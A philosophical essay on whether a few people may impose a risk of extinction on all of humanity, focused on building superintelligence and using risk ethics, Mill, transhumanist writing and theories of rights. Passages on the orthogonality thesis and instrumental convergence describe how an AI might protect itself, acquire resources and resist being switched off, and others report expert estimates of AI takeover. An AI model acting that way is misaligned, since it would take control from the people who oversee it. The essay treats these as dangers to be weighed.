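# The ethics of risking all of humanity: transhumanist projects, superintelligence and the people who did not choose

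## What it means to put all of humanity at risk

The ethics of risk is the part of moral philosophy concerned with when one person may expose another to a chance of harm. Most of its examples are local, such as a driver endangering pedestrians or a factory endangering the town downwind. A few technological projects raise the same question about everyone alive. The leading example today is the attempt to build superintelligence, an AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every kind of thinking. Some of the people building it think it could kill everyone. Others, and often the same people, hope it will end disease and slow or stop ageing. Slowing or stopping ageing is a goal of transhumanism, the view that people may and should use technology to go beyond present human limits.

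In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, the mathematician Häggström (2025) uses a taxi ride to explore the subject. A passenger sits in the back with two close family members. A bridge ahead has begun to lift for a ship, and the driver, annoyed at the delay, asks the three of them whether to try to jump it. Jumping would save five minutes but carries a 1% chance of a crash that kills everyone in the car. The passengers of course decline. For someone with forty years left to live, a 1% chance of death takes away almost five months of life on average, far more than the five minutes saved.

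Häggström then compares the taxi driver with Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who in August 2025 was about to decide whether to release the company's model GPT-5. Häggström sees three differences, and thinks each gives Altman more reason for restraint than the driver has. First, nobody has a reliable figure for the chance that a new AI model causes a catastrophe. Second, the possible gains and losses are both vastly larger. Third, unlike the driver, who asks, Altman has asked few or none of the eight billion people whose lives might depend on the answer.

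The taxi comparison seems right about the missing permission and the missing probability. It is less clearly right about the stakes, because the possible good grows along with the possible harm. Saving five minutes is trivial and curing most diseases would not be, so the comparison doesn't show what to think of a gamble with a very large possible benefit. OpenAI went on to release GPT-5 and everyone survived, but that doesn't show there was no gamble, since a driver who clears the gap has still gambled with the passengers.

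The choice has at least one precedent. Some Manhattan Project physicists worried that the first nuclear test might ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth. Most thought this very unlikely, and three who looked into it more closely agreed. They ended their report, dated 1946, by calling further work on the subject "highly desirable", but the test had already taken place in July 1945. Although physicists now know that the atmosphere could not have caught fire, Häggström points out that the people in charge did not know this when they went ahead.

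### Risk and existential risk

In everyday speech, a risk is a situation in which something bad may or may not happen. Specialists use the word more narrowly, and the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson distinguishes five technical meanings in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007). The word can mean an unwanted event (lung cancer is a risk for smokers), the cause of one (smoking is a risk), or the probability of one (the risk that a smoking-related disease shortens a smoker's life is about 50%). Risk analysts usually mean the probability of an event multiplied by its severity, often counted in deaths. Decision theorists say a decision is made "under risk" when the chooser knows the probabilities and "under uncertainty" when the chooser does not.

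Philosophers mostly use the everyday meaning of risk, with good reason in the case of extinction. Multiplying a 5% chance of extinction by 8 billion lives gives 400 million expected deaths, which could not be the actual outcome, since either everyone dies or no one does. Known probabilities are also hard to obtain. Hansson notes that engineers can count past failures of a machine part with a long record, but have to rely on expert judgement for a new type of part. Superintelligence is an extreme case of a new technology, so estimates of its risk also depend on expert judgement.

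A risk imposition is an act that gives another person a chance of harm, whether or not the harm then happens. Someone who drives recklessly through a town and hits nobody has still imposed a risk on the pedestrians, and many people think the driver has wronged them.

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of humanity's prospects. The latter includes futures in which people survive but never again control what happens to them. Häggström counts superintelligence among these risks. He argues that evolution is imperfect, so human intelligence is unlikely to be the highest possible, and that if thinking is information processing, a machine could do it better and may do so soon. Unless its makers succeed in giving it goals that fit human values, it may develop different goals and put them first.

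Häggström relies on two ideas from earlier writers to explain why an AI whose goals differ from ours would be dangerous. The orthogonality thesis is that a very intelligent system could have almost any ultimate goal, including a silly one such as making as many paperclips as possible. Instrumental convergence is the idea that almost any ultimate goal gives a capable system reason to protect itself and acquire resources, which would bring it into conflict with people who want to switch it off or who need the same resources. Both ideas have critics, but together they explain how an AI could be lethal even if nobody built it to be hostile.

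### Who decides, who is exposed and who benefits

Hansson (2018), in *How to Perform an Ethical Risk Analysis (eRA)*, begins the analysis of a risky policy by sorting the people concerned into three roles: the decision-maker, the risk-exposed and the beneficiary. One person can hold more than one role. A solo climber holds all three, because she picks the route, could fall, and enjoys the view from the top. A polluting factory divides the roles between the owner, who decides how much to filter the smoke and keeps the money saved, and the people downwind, who breathe the smoke.

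Douglas, Lacey and Howard (2025) borrow a classification from the philosopher Jonathan Wolff, in which the climber's pattern is called individualism and the factory's an externality. An externality creates moral hazard, because an owner who does not breathe the smoke will tolerate too much of it. They also describe a paternalist pattern, in which one party decides while another both bears the risk and stands to benefit. Their example is a surgical tool designed by an AI system. The tool may help or harm the patient, but the system's developer has made the choices that determine which tools it can design.

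An AI company is partly like the factory owner, because its founders and investors collect money and prestige that most people will never share. But the public is also supposed to benefit if superintelligence goes well, and the founders would die too if it killed everyone. To that extent the case is closer to paternalism, although it is unusual for a paternalist to face the same danger as the people they decide for.

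In the taxi case, by contrast, all four people in the car would save five minutes, all four might die, and all four have a say because the driver asks. If the driver did not ask, the passengers would be in roughly the same position as the rest of humanity in Häggström's comparison.

### The five per cent case

People arguing about superintelligence often shift from whether the gamble is permissible to how likely disaster is. A simplified example, the five per cent case, separates these questions. In it, a few people could start a project with a 5% chance of killing all 8 billion people at once and a 95% chance of giving everyone a far longer life. The 5% is an assumption, not an estimate of the danger from AI or anything else. Decision theorists often simplify in this way, by treating an unknown probability as known.

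The example is favorable to the project because everyone shares the benefits, so nobody can complain that a few people are getting rich at the expense of the many. The risk still differs from those that people ordinarily impose on each other.

First, nobody can opt out. People who dislike the factory's smoke can move away, though moving is a burden. Douglas and colleagues compare the passenger in a self-driving taxi, who chose to get in, with other people on the road, who can do little except campaign for a ban. In the five per cent case, all 8 billion people are in the position of those other road users, and they can't avoid the risk by going elsewhere.

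If each of 8 billion people faced an independent 5% chance of dying, about 400 million would die and 7.6 billion would survive. A 5% chance that everyone dies at once gives each person the same chance of dying, but the risk is correlated, so either all 8 billion die or none do.

Extinction also leaves nobody to pay or receive compensation, and nobody to learn from the mistake. When a factory poisons a river, a court can make the owner pay the injured or their families. Engineers also learn from accidents, even after careful testing. Hansson recounts that safety engineers tested air bags on dummies of many sizes before the bags became common in cars around 1990. The bags still injured a considerable number of people, mostly slightly, and engineers made them safer by studying real crashes.

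The remaining difference seems to favour the project: the people who decide are exposed to the risk too. They therefore don't have the factory owner's moral hazard, and their willingness to stake their own lives is some evidence that they believe what they say about the benefits. But this may not give them permission to risk other people's lives, since the taxi driver, who would also have died in the crash, still had to ask for consent.

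### How likely people think it is

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had spent three years at OpenAI and then at its rival Anthropic, resigned and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". According to Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, Coxon said that their safety work cannot keep up with the pressure to compete, though Coxon did not call it fake, and that private companies should not be making this decision alone. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (getting an AI's goals to match what people want), publicly agreed with Coxon. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10%, and said Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. However, Maxwell (2026) notes in *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All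 Humans’* that Hubinger considers the current risk low.

Paul Christiano, who pioneered the training of AI models on people's ratings of their answers, similarly warned in Toronto that November of a high risk of an AI takeover within three years, as Field (2026) reported for Forbes Australia in *'Sock puppets'*. Christiano uses "takeover" to mean that AI systems control what happens on Earth and people can no longer stop them, as Wells (2026) explains in *Driverless*. This is not the same as extinction, but he thinks it reasonably likely that many people would die in the process. He puts the three-year chance of a takeover at "something like a coin flip" if development runs as fast as possible. In an interview covered by Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, he said the figure for the next year alone is closer to 10% than to 1%. Christiano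 sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation but was speaking as a private citizen.

These numbers cover different events over different periods, so averaging them makes no sense. They are also personal judgements, not based on any record of past cases. But they do show that some well-informed people close to the work believe the danger is large.

Many people disagree. In *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, the technology journalist Franzen (2026) argues that an AI powerful enough to threaten humanity would also be intelligent enough to value it, and that people could fight back with friendly AIs of similar power. Franzen worries far more about humans using AI to hurt one another. The first argument conflicts with the orthogonality thesis, and an appeal to intelligence is not enough to refute that thesis. The second argument is stronger, but it depends on friendly AIs existing,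 and Hubinger's admission about alignment gives some reason to doubt that they will.

Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, argues that whatever technology executives really believe, talk of the apocalypse lets them avoid the harms AI already does, and that it came just as opposition to data centres and to AI in classrooms was growing. Other sceptics regard the warnings as advertising, since a product that might end the world must be powerful. Coxon denied that it was a "marketing stunt", according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), and left the industry altogether, which someone trying to promote it would be unlikely to do. Lennard is still right that a society can neglect present harms while it argues about future ones. But that is a reason to deal with both, and it does not change the probability of extinction.

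The ethical question arises for anyone who thinks the probability that superintelligence will kill everyone is more than negligible, wherever that threshold lies, and especially for developers who think so. A developer who believes the probability is 10% and carries on has decided that the gamble is worth taking with other people's lives, even if the sceptics are right that superintelligence threatens nobody.

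## Taking a risk oneself and imposing it on others

Most people think that someone may gamble with their own life in ways they may not gamble with anyone else's. Knutsson (2025), in *Ethical analysis of purported risks and disasters*, gives a clear example. An old hermit with no family or friends lives in the wilderness and swims for exercise and enjoyment, despite some risk of drowning. The outcome affects no one else. Knutsson finds this much less morally problematic than putting another person at risk. This seems right, because the hermit, even if foolish, hasn't wronged anybody.

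The hermit's risk is self-regarding, meaning that it could harm only the person who chooses it. An other-regarding risk could harm people other than the chooser, whether or not it could also harm the chooser. A dangerous superintelligence project is therefore other-regarding even if its builders would die along with everyone else.

### The asymmetry argument

The classic defence of people like the hermit comes from the philosopher John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859). Mill's harm principle is that society may use force or pressure against a competent adult only to prevent harm to others. The adult's own good is not a sufficient reason. "Over himself, over his own body and mind," Mill writes, "the individual is sovereign." Other people may therefore argue or plead with the hermit, but they may not drag the hermit out of the lake.

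Mill was writing about when society may interfere, which is not quite the same question as when an act is wrong. But the idea of sovereignty suggests an argument about risk:

1. A competent adult may accept a large risk to their own life.
2. What makes this permissible is the adult's authority over that life.
3. Nobody has the same authority over another competent adult's life.
4. So the permission to risk one's own life does not carry over to the lives of others.

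The argument rules out only one defence of imposing a risk on others: "I'd take this bet myself, so I may take it for you." Anyone who imposes a risk needs some other justification. Putting others at risk can still be permissible, as it is in ordinary driving. Knutsson gives the example of rushing a badly injured person to hospital, driving slightly faster and less carefully than usual, to spare them chronic pain. This adds a little to the danger for pedestrians but still seems right.

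Almost nobody lives like the hermit, so purely self-regarding risks may not exist in practice. A climber who falls may leave children behind, and the rescuers may fall too. Mill limited the protected sphere to conduct that affects only the agent "directly, and in the first instance", or that affects others with their free and undeceived consent. That makes the distinction a matter of degree, but the differences can be very large. The climber's children could lose a parent, which is serious, but they are not exposed to the fall themselves. In the five per cent case, the other 8 billion people stand to lose exactly what the builders do.

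Authority seems to matter in its own right, although one could argue that the hermit's swim is permissible simply because the hermit gets both the benefit and the danger. Suppose a surgeon correctly believes that an operation with a 5% death rate would be good for a patient, who understands all this and refuses. The surgeon may not operate, even though every benefit and every risk would be the patient's. That might be because cutting someone open without permission is wrong even when it is safe. But it also seems wrong for a taxi driver to jump a lifting bridge to get passengers to a wonderful party after they have asked to be let out, and the driver doesn't cut anyone. A large benefit to the people at risk may still count for something.

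The claim that nobody has authority over others has exceptions. Parents decide for small children, and governments claim authority over citizens. Neither exception gives a private company authority over competent adults around the world. Mill reasonably excluded children from his principle of liberty, but he also excluded whole societies that he considered immature, and he thought despotism a legitimate way to govern them if it improved them. Experts who decide that the public is too ignorant to have a say about superintelligence reason in a similar way.

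Mill based individual sovereignty on utility, which he regarded as the final test in ethics. He thought that people do better when they are left to run their own lives. Someone who agrees with him could hold that a big enough expected benefit would justify overriding other people's authority over their lives. The asymmetry argument is therefore more secure for those who think this authority matters apart from its good effects than for strict utilitarians, for whom the argument is at best a good rule of thumb.

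### From magnet implants to superintelligence

Transhumanists have written a great deal in defence of risk-taking, and much of it concerns people's own bodies. Sandberg (2013), in *Morphological Freedom*, an essay based on a talk from 2001, defends a right to modify one's body or leave it alone. He argues that people have a right to life and a right to seek happiness, but can exercise neither unless they are free to act, which they aren't if somebody else controls their bodies. He concludes that people have a right to their own bodies, and a right to change them if their happiness depends on it. The right is negative, so others must not stop a person who wants green skin, for example, but they need not help or pay for it.

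Some people already take risks with their own bodies. In a later chapter, *Morphological freedom and the limits to transforming the body*, Sandberg describes Todd Huffman, who had a magnet implanted in a fingertip and found he could feel nearby motors and live cables. Elizabeth Parrish, the head of a biotechnology company, says she went to a clinic outside the United States and took an experimental gene therapy meant to build muscle and slow ageing. She defends this as treatment for ageing, which she considers a lethal hereditary disease. Sandberg does think there are limits, because taking too much risk can be a sign that someone is not thinking clearly. He suggests the real test is whether they handle the risk responsibly, as Huffman did when he carefully worked out how to make his implant safer.

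So far the asymmetry argument is fully consistent with transhumanism. Sandberg restricts his essay to informed, consenting adults, and one of his practical arguments counts against projects that endanger everyone. He says that individuals make mistakes as often as governments do, but that their mistakes mostly affect only themselves, while centralised power will "broadcast error" to people who have little recourse. Sandberg had compulsory medicine in mind, but the argument applies at least as well to a company building a superintelligence, whose mistake could affect everyone on Earth. Someone who accepts his whole case for green skin therefore also has a reason to reject the five per cent case.

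Mind uploading carries much larger stakes for the individual. Uploading would mean copying a person's psychology into a computer and, in the version discussed here, destroying the original brain. The inventor Ray Kurzweil expects people to do this and become vastly more intelligent. The philosopher John Searle argues that a computer only manipulates symbols, without understanding them. If he is right, a person who uploads dies, and a machine with no inner life takes their place.

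Agar (2011), in *Ray Kurzweil and Uploading*, treats the choice of whether to upload as a bet, which he calls Searle's wager. People who refuse to upload live either way, and they still get any enhancements that leave the brain intact. People who upload get much more if Kurzweil is right and die if Searle is right. Agar imagines someone who is 80% confident in Kurzweil. That is enough confidence to defend the view in a philosophy seminar, but uploading would then carry a 20% chance of death, which Agar thinks is too high. He expects that by the time uploading is possible, medicine will have made lives very long anyway, so people would have more to lose. He also doubts that the extra benefits are worth as much to us as their size suggests. Most people would prefer a one-in-ten chance of $1 million to a one-in-a-thousand chance of $100 million, although both are worth $100,000 on average.

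The philosopher Neil Levy replies in *Searle's wager* that nobody could live by a rule of avoiding every action that might lead to death, because there are too many of them. This is a good objection to Agar's boldest claim, that uploading is irrational for anyone who isn't certain of surviving it, since people cross roads despite the risk. It is a weaker objection to his example, since nobody would cross a road for a small benefit if the chance of dying were 20%. Levy also thinks uploading is likely to have a lower chance of killing someone than Agar supposes, and this may be the more important disagreement.

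It doesn't much matter here who wins this argument, because Agar's conclusion is about prudence. If he is right, the person who uploads is making a mistake, but it is their mistake to make, and Mill would allow us only to plead with them. The same goes for a solo version of the five per cent case. Someone offered a 95% chance of a far longer life and a 5% chance of immediate death could reasonably accept or refuse, and even someone who accepted unreasonably would wrong nobody else. Uploading might not stay private, however. Agar doubts that unmodified humans could live safely for long beside uploaded minds whose power kept growing. If he is right about that, the choice to upload is self-regarding for the first few people and becomes less so as more join them.

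Heritable gene editing, which changes the genes that parents pass on, places more of the risk on others. The parents choose it, but the child bears the consequences and may pass them on. Critics such as the journalist Sloat, in *Why Morphological Freedom Is a Fantasy*, object that complete freedom to modify the body could endanger future generations. Sandberg's argument is not enough to meet this objection, because an embryo is not a consenting adult, and he sets such cases aside as special. Defenders can reply that parents always make choices that shape their children, including whether to have them at all, which seems fair for small risks. Even then, the parents would be relying on their authority as parents, not on authority over their own bodies. A botched edit would begin in one family rather than everywhere at once.

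Superintelligence is the extreme case, because a few people's decision to build it exposes everyone to the risk. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares want to stop the race to build it. In *Are you anti-technology?*, on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they distinguish gambling with one's own life, with customers' lives, with bystanders' lives and with the whole species. They say that a mad invention that endangers only informed volunteers is the volunteers' business.

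### The Proactionary Principle

The Proactionary Principle, the best-known transhumanist rule for new technology, gives less weight to this distinction. Max More, a philosopher who chaired the Extropy Institute, a transhumanist organisation, developed it as an alternative to the precautionary principle. A common version of that principle holds that people should take precautions against a threatened harm even before science has established its causes, and that whoever proposes an activity must show that it is safe. *The Proactionary Principle* (2005) instead places the burden of proof on those who want restrictions, because it holds that the freedom to innovate is valuable to humanity.

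There are serious reasons for the reversal. Advocates of precaution often imagine the worst a technology could do while assuming that doing without it is harmless. But people also die from infection, hunger and ageing, and a society that had always waited for proof of safety might never have had X-rays, electricity or chlorinated water. The principle therefore requires decision-makers to give lost opportunities as much weight as direct harms, and to judge technological risks by the same standard as natural ones.

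The principle partly covers risks to bystanders, since it also requires decision-makers to consider the interests of everyone who might be affected and to keep the process open to their input. In a revision circulated that November, More (2005) added that people weigh the same values differently and should make their own tradeoffs "whenever feasible". This fits the asymmetry argument well when each person can decide separately, as with a drug or an implant, but it gives much less guidance when one decision settles the matter for everyone. The revised principle gives those at risk input but no veto, since none of its ten components requires their consent.

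The principle still gives the 5% case less support than one might expect. More allows restrictions when a possible harm is both probable and severe, and a 5% chance of killing everyone is surely both. He would discount a harm according to how well people could adapt to it, but nobody can adapt to extinction. He prefers compensation, repair and learning by acting to prohibition, but all three require survivors. However, More also gives known threats priority over hypothetical ones and immediate threats priority over distant ones. A builder could use those clauses to dismiss the danger from superintelligence as speculation, but not while accepting the stipulated 5%.

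Treating natural and technological risks equally makes sense when a hospital decides what to spend money on, since a death from a natural toxin is as bad as a death from a synthetic one, but it is a misleading guide to what people may do to each other. If a pandemic arises in the wild and kills a million people, nobody has wronged them, but someone who knowingly released the virus would have. The asymmetry argument is about who had the authority to take the risk, a question that doesn't arise for nature.

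Holbrook and Briggle (2013), in *Knowing and acting*, observe that how much knowledge people demand before acting is likely to depend on their position. By that logic, a factory owner would rather act first and fix problems later, while the people downwind would rather wait. But restrictions can also be imposed on people. Discussing nanotechnology, More (2006) warned that global regulation could leave everyone living under the most restrictive policy available. A worldwide ban on superintelligence would likewise decide for everyone, including those who would gladly take the gamble. Still, a ban imposes less than the gamble does, because it leaves people facing the dangers they already faced and a later generation can lift it.

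### A transhumanist who changed his mind

Yudkowsky was once among the people pressing ahead. *Raised in Technophilia* (Yudkowsky, 2008) describes how he grew up believing that scientists and engineers had brought nearly every improvement in human life and that people who worried about risks had mostly stood in their way. He still thought in 2008 that the belief was partly right. One source he cites estimated that slow drug approval in the United States prevents 5,000 casualties a year but causes at least 20,000 to 120,000, which, if roughly right, means that caution has been killing people.

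Around 1997 or 1998 he noticed that molecular nanotechnology, machines that build things atom by atom, might wipe out humanity. He was already planning to build AI as fast as possible, and he took this danger as a reason to do so, because he decided that AI had to arrive before nanotechnology. He had always known that individuals could die, but he could not take seriously the possibility of losing everything: "Lives could be lost, but not the Future."

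Yudkowsky changed his mind in late 2002, when he looked back at his 1997 AI proposals and saw what they would have done if they had worked. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, he recalls having had careful arguments for tolerating the risk of going ahead without full knowledge. He came to think that the quality of the arguments didn't matter, because neither a clever case for stepping on unknown ground nor being more careful than one's rivals stops a landmine from going off. The only policy that would have saved him was "I will not proceed until I know positively that the ground is safe."

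The reasons Yudkowsky gives for stopping concern ignorance and irreversibility, and they would apply just as well to the last person on Earth. He doesn't report realising that he had no right to gamble with other people's lives. His posts mention six billion deaths, but his favourite image is of a man holding a gun to his own head. He drew a line between losses from which humanity can recover and the loss of everything, not between his own life and other people's.

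Yudkowsky's later work with Soares discusses volunteers and bystanders, but it doesn't fully adopt the asymmetry argument either. On the book's website, If Anyone Builds It, they say they would applaud some technologies that hurt bystanders. Their example is London's coal smoke, which caused a lot of lung cancer while industry raised living standards generally. The people who breathed the smoke had not agreed to it, but Yudkowsky and Soares think the world ended up better off. They think AI differs mainly in its scope and its terrible odds. A reader who thinks the Londoners were wronged will object to superintelligence even at odds that Yudkowsky and Soares might accept.

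### Does sharing the risk excuse it?

Builders who would die with everyone else don't have the factory owner's moral hazard, which is a point in their favour. But suppose a skydiver has a parachute that fails one time in twenty. The skydiver is free to jump alone. If the skydiver straps on an unwilling stranger and jumps, the stranger has every right to be furious, even though both face the same 5% chance of death. Sharing the risk shows that the skydiver is sincere, and perhaps brave, but the stranger still hasn't agreed to it.

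Medicine has faced a similar question, because scientists have a long history of experimenting on themselves. Sandberg notes that a scientist who does this usually understands the risks better than any recruit could, so the consent is unusually well informed. But that consent covers only the scientist. When the engineer Kevin Warwick linked his nervous system to a computer, his wife also had an implant so they could exchange neural signals, and she had to consent for herself. Some critics also worry that colleagues on the same team might feel pressure to take dangerous risks because the boss has.

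Sharing the risk is not even very good evidence that the risk is acceptable. Builders are a self-selected group, presumably more confident in their work and keener on its rewards than most people are. In *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, Hansson (2004) imagines finding a revolver while hunting for lost ammunition, checking it carefully and concluding that he knows it is empty. If somebody then points it at his head and asks to pull the trigger, he will refuse. He isn't being inconsistent, because betting a life requires more certainty than an everyday task does. By extension, a person who is sure the gun is empty may point it at their own head, however foolish that would be, but their certainty doesn't permit them to point it at anyone else's. Hansson says that for someone outside the field, the possibility that the experts are wrong may be the largest part of the risk.

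One passage in Mill suits builders better than the harm principle does. When society has no good way to hold people responsible for harming others, Mill says, they should judge themselves "all the more rigidly", because nobody else will be able to. He was not thinking of extinction, but no court could try the builders after it. Their own exposure to the danger ought to make them careful, but it can't replace the judgement of people who would never have taken the risk.

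### How people treat risks to themselves and to others

People seem to tolerate far more danger when they choose it. The engineer Chauncey Starr (1969), in *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk*, compared deaths per hour of exposure with rough money values for the benefits of various activities. He concluded that, for similar benefits, the public accepts voluntary risks, such as skiing and hunting, that are about a thousand times as great as involuntary ones, such as electric power.

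Starr's figure assumes that the risks society lives with are risks it finds acceptable. But people may put up with a danger because they don't know about it, can't afford to avoid it, or have never had a say. For *How Safe Is Safe Enough?*, Baruch Fischhoff and colleagues (1978) instead asked 76 people, recruited through the League of Women Voters, an American civic group, to rate the risks and benefits of 30 activities and technologies. The participants generally thought existing risks were too high, which casts doubt on Starr's assumption. They wanted stricter standards for involuntary risks, as Starr would have predicted, but also for risks that were unfamiliar or hard to control, and involuntary risks are often both. The study therefore supports a double standard but doesn't show how much of it is due to choice alone. Its sample was also small and drawn through a single civic group, so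 the results may not hold for the wider public.

Other experiments test whether people choose differently on someone else's behalf. Typically, participants choose between a safe option and a gamble, once for themselves and once for another person, or different participants make each choice. *Do our risk preferences change when we make decisions for others?* (Batteux, Ferguson and Tunney, 2019) pooled such experiments and found no clear overall difference. *Decision making for others involving risk* (Polman and Wu, 2020) found a small tendency to take more risk for others than for oneself. On average, then, people in these experiments were no more cautious for others than for themselves.

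These results describe how people behave, so none of them can establish that the asymmetry argument is right. Even if people took wild risks with strangers' money, the strangers could still object. Starr's factor of a thousand also cannot be used to convert a risk someone may take into one they may impose. If someone may accept a 5% chance of their own death, it does not follow that they may impose a 0.005% chance on everyone else. The experiments are also very different from the 5% case, since the stakes are usually small or imaginary and the experimenter has put the participant in charge of the choice, whereas nobody has put the builders of superintelligence in charge of 8 billion lives.

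Starr's work and the survey that criticised it both suggest that the distinction between chosen and imposed risk is widespread outside philosophy, so a builder who ignores it should expect most people to object. If people are no more careful with others' stakes than with their own, it would be unwise to rely on the builders' caution to protect everyone else.

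## Whether people have a right not to be put at risk

A driver speeds down a residential street while looking at a phone and misses a child by a few inches. The child is facing the other way and never finds out. Nobody is hurt or frightened, yet the driver seems to have wronged the child in particular. If so, people may have a right not to be put at risk, as well as a right not to be harmed. Such a right would explain why risking other people's lives needs a justification. It would also mean that a dangerous superintelligence project could wrong 8 billion people even if everything went well.

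### Wrongs without harm

The philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson (1990), in *The Realm of Rights*, imagines playing Russian roulette on a man who never finds out. The gun doesn't fire, and Thomson doesn't think she has harmed him. In her view, a chance of death isn't a harm in itself, even though people would often rather have a bruise for certain than a small chance of death. She thinks the act is wrong simply because it imposes a high risk without a good reason, and that there is no need to add that it infringes a right of his.

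Thomson has a reason for leaving rights out. Suppose a landowner throws a log onto the public highway, and a neighbour who walks there every morning sees it in time. If every risk infringes a right, the landowner has infringed the rights of the neighbour, of people who use the road only now and then, and of somebody in Hong Kong that day who might conceivably have flown in and tripped over the log. Thomson would prefer a theory that doesn't imply this.

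But her explanation leaves out the victim. Smith (2024), in *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right against Risk Imposition*, observes that playing Russian roulette on someone has the usual signs of infringing a right. The victim could use force to stop it, a court could punish it, and no amount of enjoyment for the shooter would justify it. The victim also seems to have a complaint that nobody else has, since the gun was pointed at him.

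The legal philosopher John Oberdiek argues that such a victim loses safe options, a view the law professor Anthony Sebok discusses in Jotwell's *Are Risks Wrong?* (2013). Someone who sets traps in a wood leaves other people with fewer places to walk safely, even if nobody steps on a trap or knows about them. Likewise, for a second or two, the speeding driver made it unsafe for the child to step off the kerb. Oberdiek counts this as a loss of autonomy, the ability to shape one's own life, even when it involves no physical or emotional injury.

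Sebok likes Oberdiek's approach but isn't convinced. He imagines pointing a revolver at a diner who doesn't notice, and pulling the trigger without firing a bullet. The diner has as many choices as before, though they are more likely to end badly. Once the danger has passed, the safe options are all back, so it is hard to see what autonomy the diner has lost. Perhaps this shows only that the loss was brief. Somebody who locks a sleeping man in his bedroom, and unlocks the door before he wakes, has arguably still taken away his freedom for the night. Oberdiek's account fits the five per cent case better than the diner's, because nobody on Earth would have a safe option while the project was under way, and the loss would last for years if the project did.

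### The paralysis problem

A right not to be put at risk faces what philosophers call the paralysis problem. If every risk violates a right, and nobody may ever violate a right, then nobody may drive or cook, because cars and gas stoves endanger other people. Even a cough puts others at risk. A toaster can start a fire that kills a neighbour, although Smith puts the odds on the order of one in billions.

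In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, Nozick (1974) asked how small a chance of a rights-violating harm is enough to violate someone's rights. The question was especially awkward for him because, as a libertarian, he thought of rights as boundaries around each person that others may not normally cross without permission.

One way to avoid paralysis is to say that people have a right only against actual harm. In her essay *Imposing Risks*, Thomson imagined turning on her stove and accidentally causing her neighbour's death. She said that it was permissible to turn on the stove, but that she ought not to have caused the death. These claims are hard to combine, since turning on the stove was how she caused it. In the later *The Realm of Rights*, she holds that someone who harms a neighbour through a freak accident infringes the neighbour's right but is not at fault.

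If people have a right not to be harmed but no right not to be put at risk, the builders of superintelligence infringe people's rights only if it harms them. If it killed everyone, people would find out that their rights had been infringed only when it was too late. Thomson could still say that building it is wrong because the risk is high, but the right would give little guidance to anyone deciding beforehand whether to build it.

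### Thresholds and trade-offs

A more popular repair is to limit the right to risks above a certain size, but it is hard to say where the threshold should be. Nozick notes that in the natural-rights tradition, even stealing a penny or a pin violates someone's rights. He finds it hard to imagine a principled minimum for probabilities in a tradition that has no minimum for harms.

Thresholds also give odd results. In *Rights, Explanation, and Risks*, McCarthy (1997) describes a man who wants to get rid of a poisonous chemical cheaply. If he dumps it in a pond, one neighbour faces a 1 in 100,000 chance of death. If he pours it into the river, a million people each face a 1 in 1,000,000 chance. If the threshold lies between these two figures, using the pond violates the neighbour's right and using the river violates nobody's, even though using the river will kill one person on average and using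 the pond will almost certainly kill no one. Smith adds the case of a man who picks one of 100,000 revolvers at random, only one of which holds a bullet, and fires it at somebody for fun. The chance of death could be smaller than any threshold we choose, but it would still be impermissible for him to fire.

None of this justifies a 5% risk. According to Hansson, the usual proposals for when a risk of death becomes a concern are 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000,000, and it is difficult to find one above 1 in 10,000. A 5% risk is 500 times higher than even that, so people who disagree about the exact threshold can still agree that 5% exceeds it.

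McCarthy drops the threshold and accepts that every risk, however small, infringes a right, but he denies that rights are absolute. For example, a man who will die without a drug may take some from a neighbour who has plenty and is away on holiday, but he owes the neighbour compensation afterwards. Similarly, a tiny risk needs only a tiny justification, speeding needs a better one, such as an emergency, and some risks are so grave that no benefit would normally justify them.

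Smith objects that this makes rights too weak, since they would give way to somebody's wish for toast. McCarthy also has to explain why a pleasure drive is fine when playing Russian roulette on someone is not, even if both carry the same tiny risk and give the same pleasure. He suggests that the shooter intends the danger, while the driver merely foresees it. Smith replies with the example of a man with a broken toaster who plays roulette on his neighbour because someone has promised him toast for doing it. The man wants only the toast and merely foresees the danger, but his act is hardly any better than the original shooter's.

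Smith's own proposal is that people have a right against harms that would be a normal outcome of an act, meaning harms that would need no special explanation. If making toast kills a neighbour, his death needs a special explanation, such as faulty wiring or a failure to raise the alarm. If roulette kills him, his death needs none, however many empty revolvers there were. The proposal therefore implies that roulette violates the neighbour's right and making toast does not. But Smith accepts that it also implies that pouring poison into a fenced-off river might violate nobody's rights, even if somebody will probably climb the fence and die.

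If the five per cent case works like a lottery in which one ticket in twenty is fatal, extinction is a normal outcome, and the gamble would infringe everyone's right. It would do so even if only one ticket in a million were fatal. For real superintelligence, the answer depends on why it might kill everyone. If Häggström is right about the danger of an AI with goals of its own, extinction might need no special explanation. But if extinction would take a long string of unrelated failures, superintelligence is more like the toaster.

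McCarthy's view gives more support to the builders, because a 95% chance of a far longer life is a very large good. He says the good must outweigh the burden, probably by a lot, but he leaves the exact amount to intuition, so his theory doesn't settle the case. But he thinks a person with a strong enough reason to infringe a right should normally still ask first, unless asking would be too onerous.

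### Compensation

Nozick considers three policies towards a risky act. Society could ban it, allow it if the person responsible pays anyone who gets hurt, or allow it if that person pays everyone exposed, hurt or not. McCarthy argues that a guaranteed payout after a harm is as good for the person at risk as money up front. Someone with a one-in-ten chance of losing $100 is equally well off, on average, with $10 now or a firm promise of $100 if the loss occurs. Paying afterwards is also much easier, because nobody has to work out the probability or find everyone who was briefly in danger.

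People killed by a risk cannot be compensated afterwards. Nozick suggests that the victim's estate could have a right to payment, and that people could sell this right to a company while they were alive. They would then have money to enjoy whether or not the risk killed them. In the five per cent case, however, the company could collect only after human extinction, so it would offer nothing for the right.

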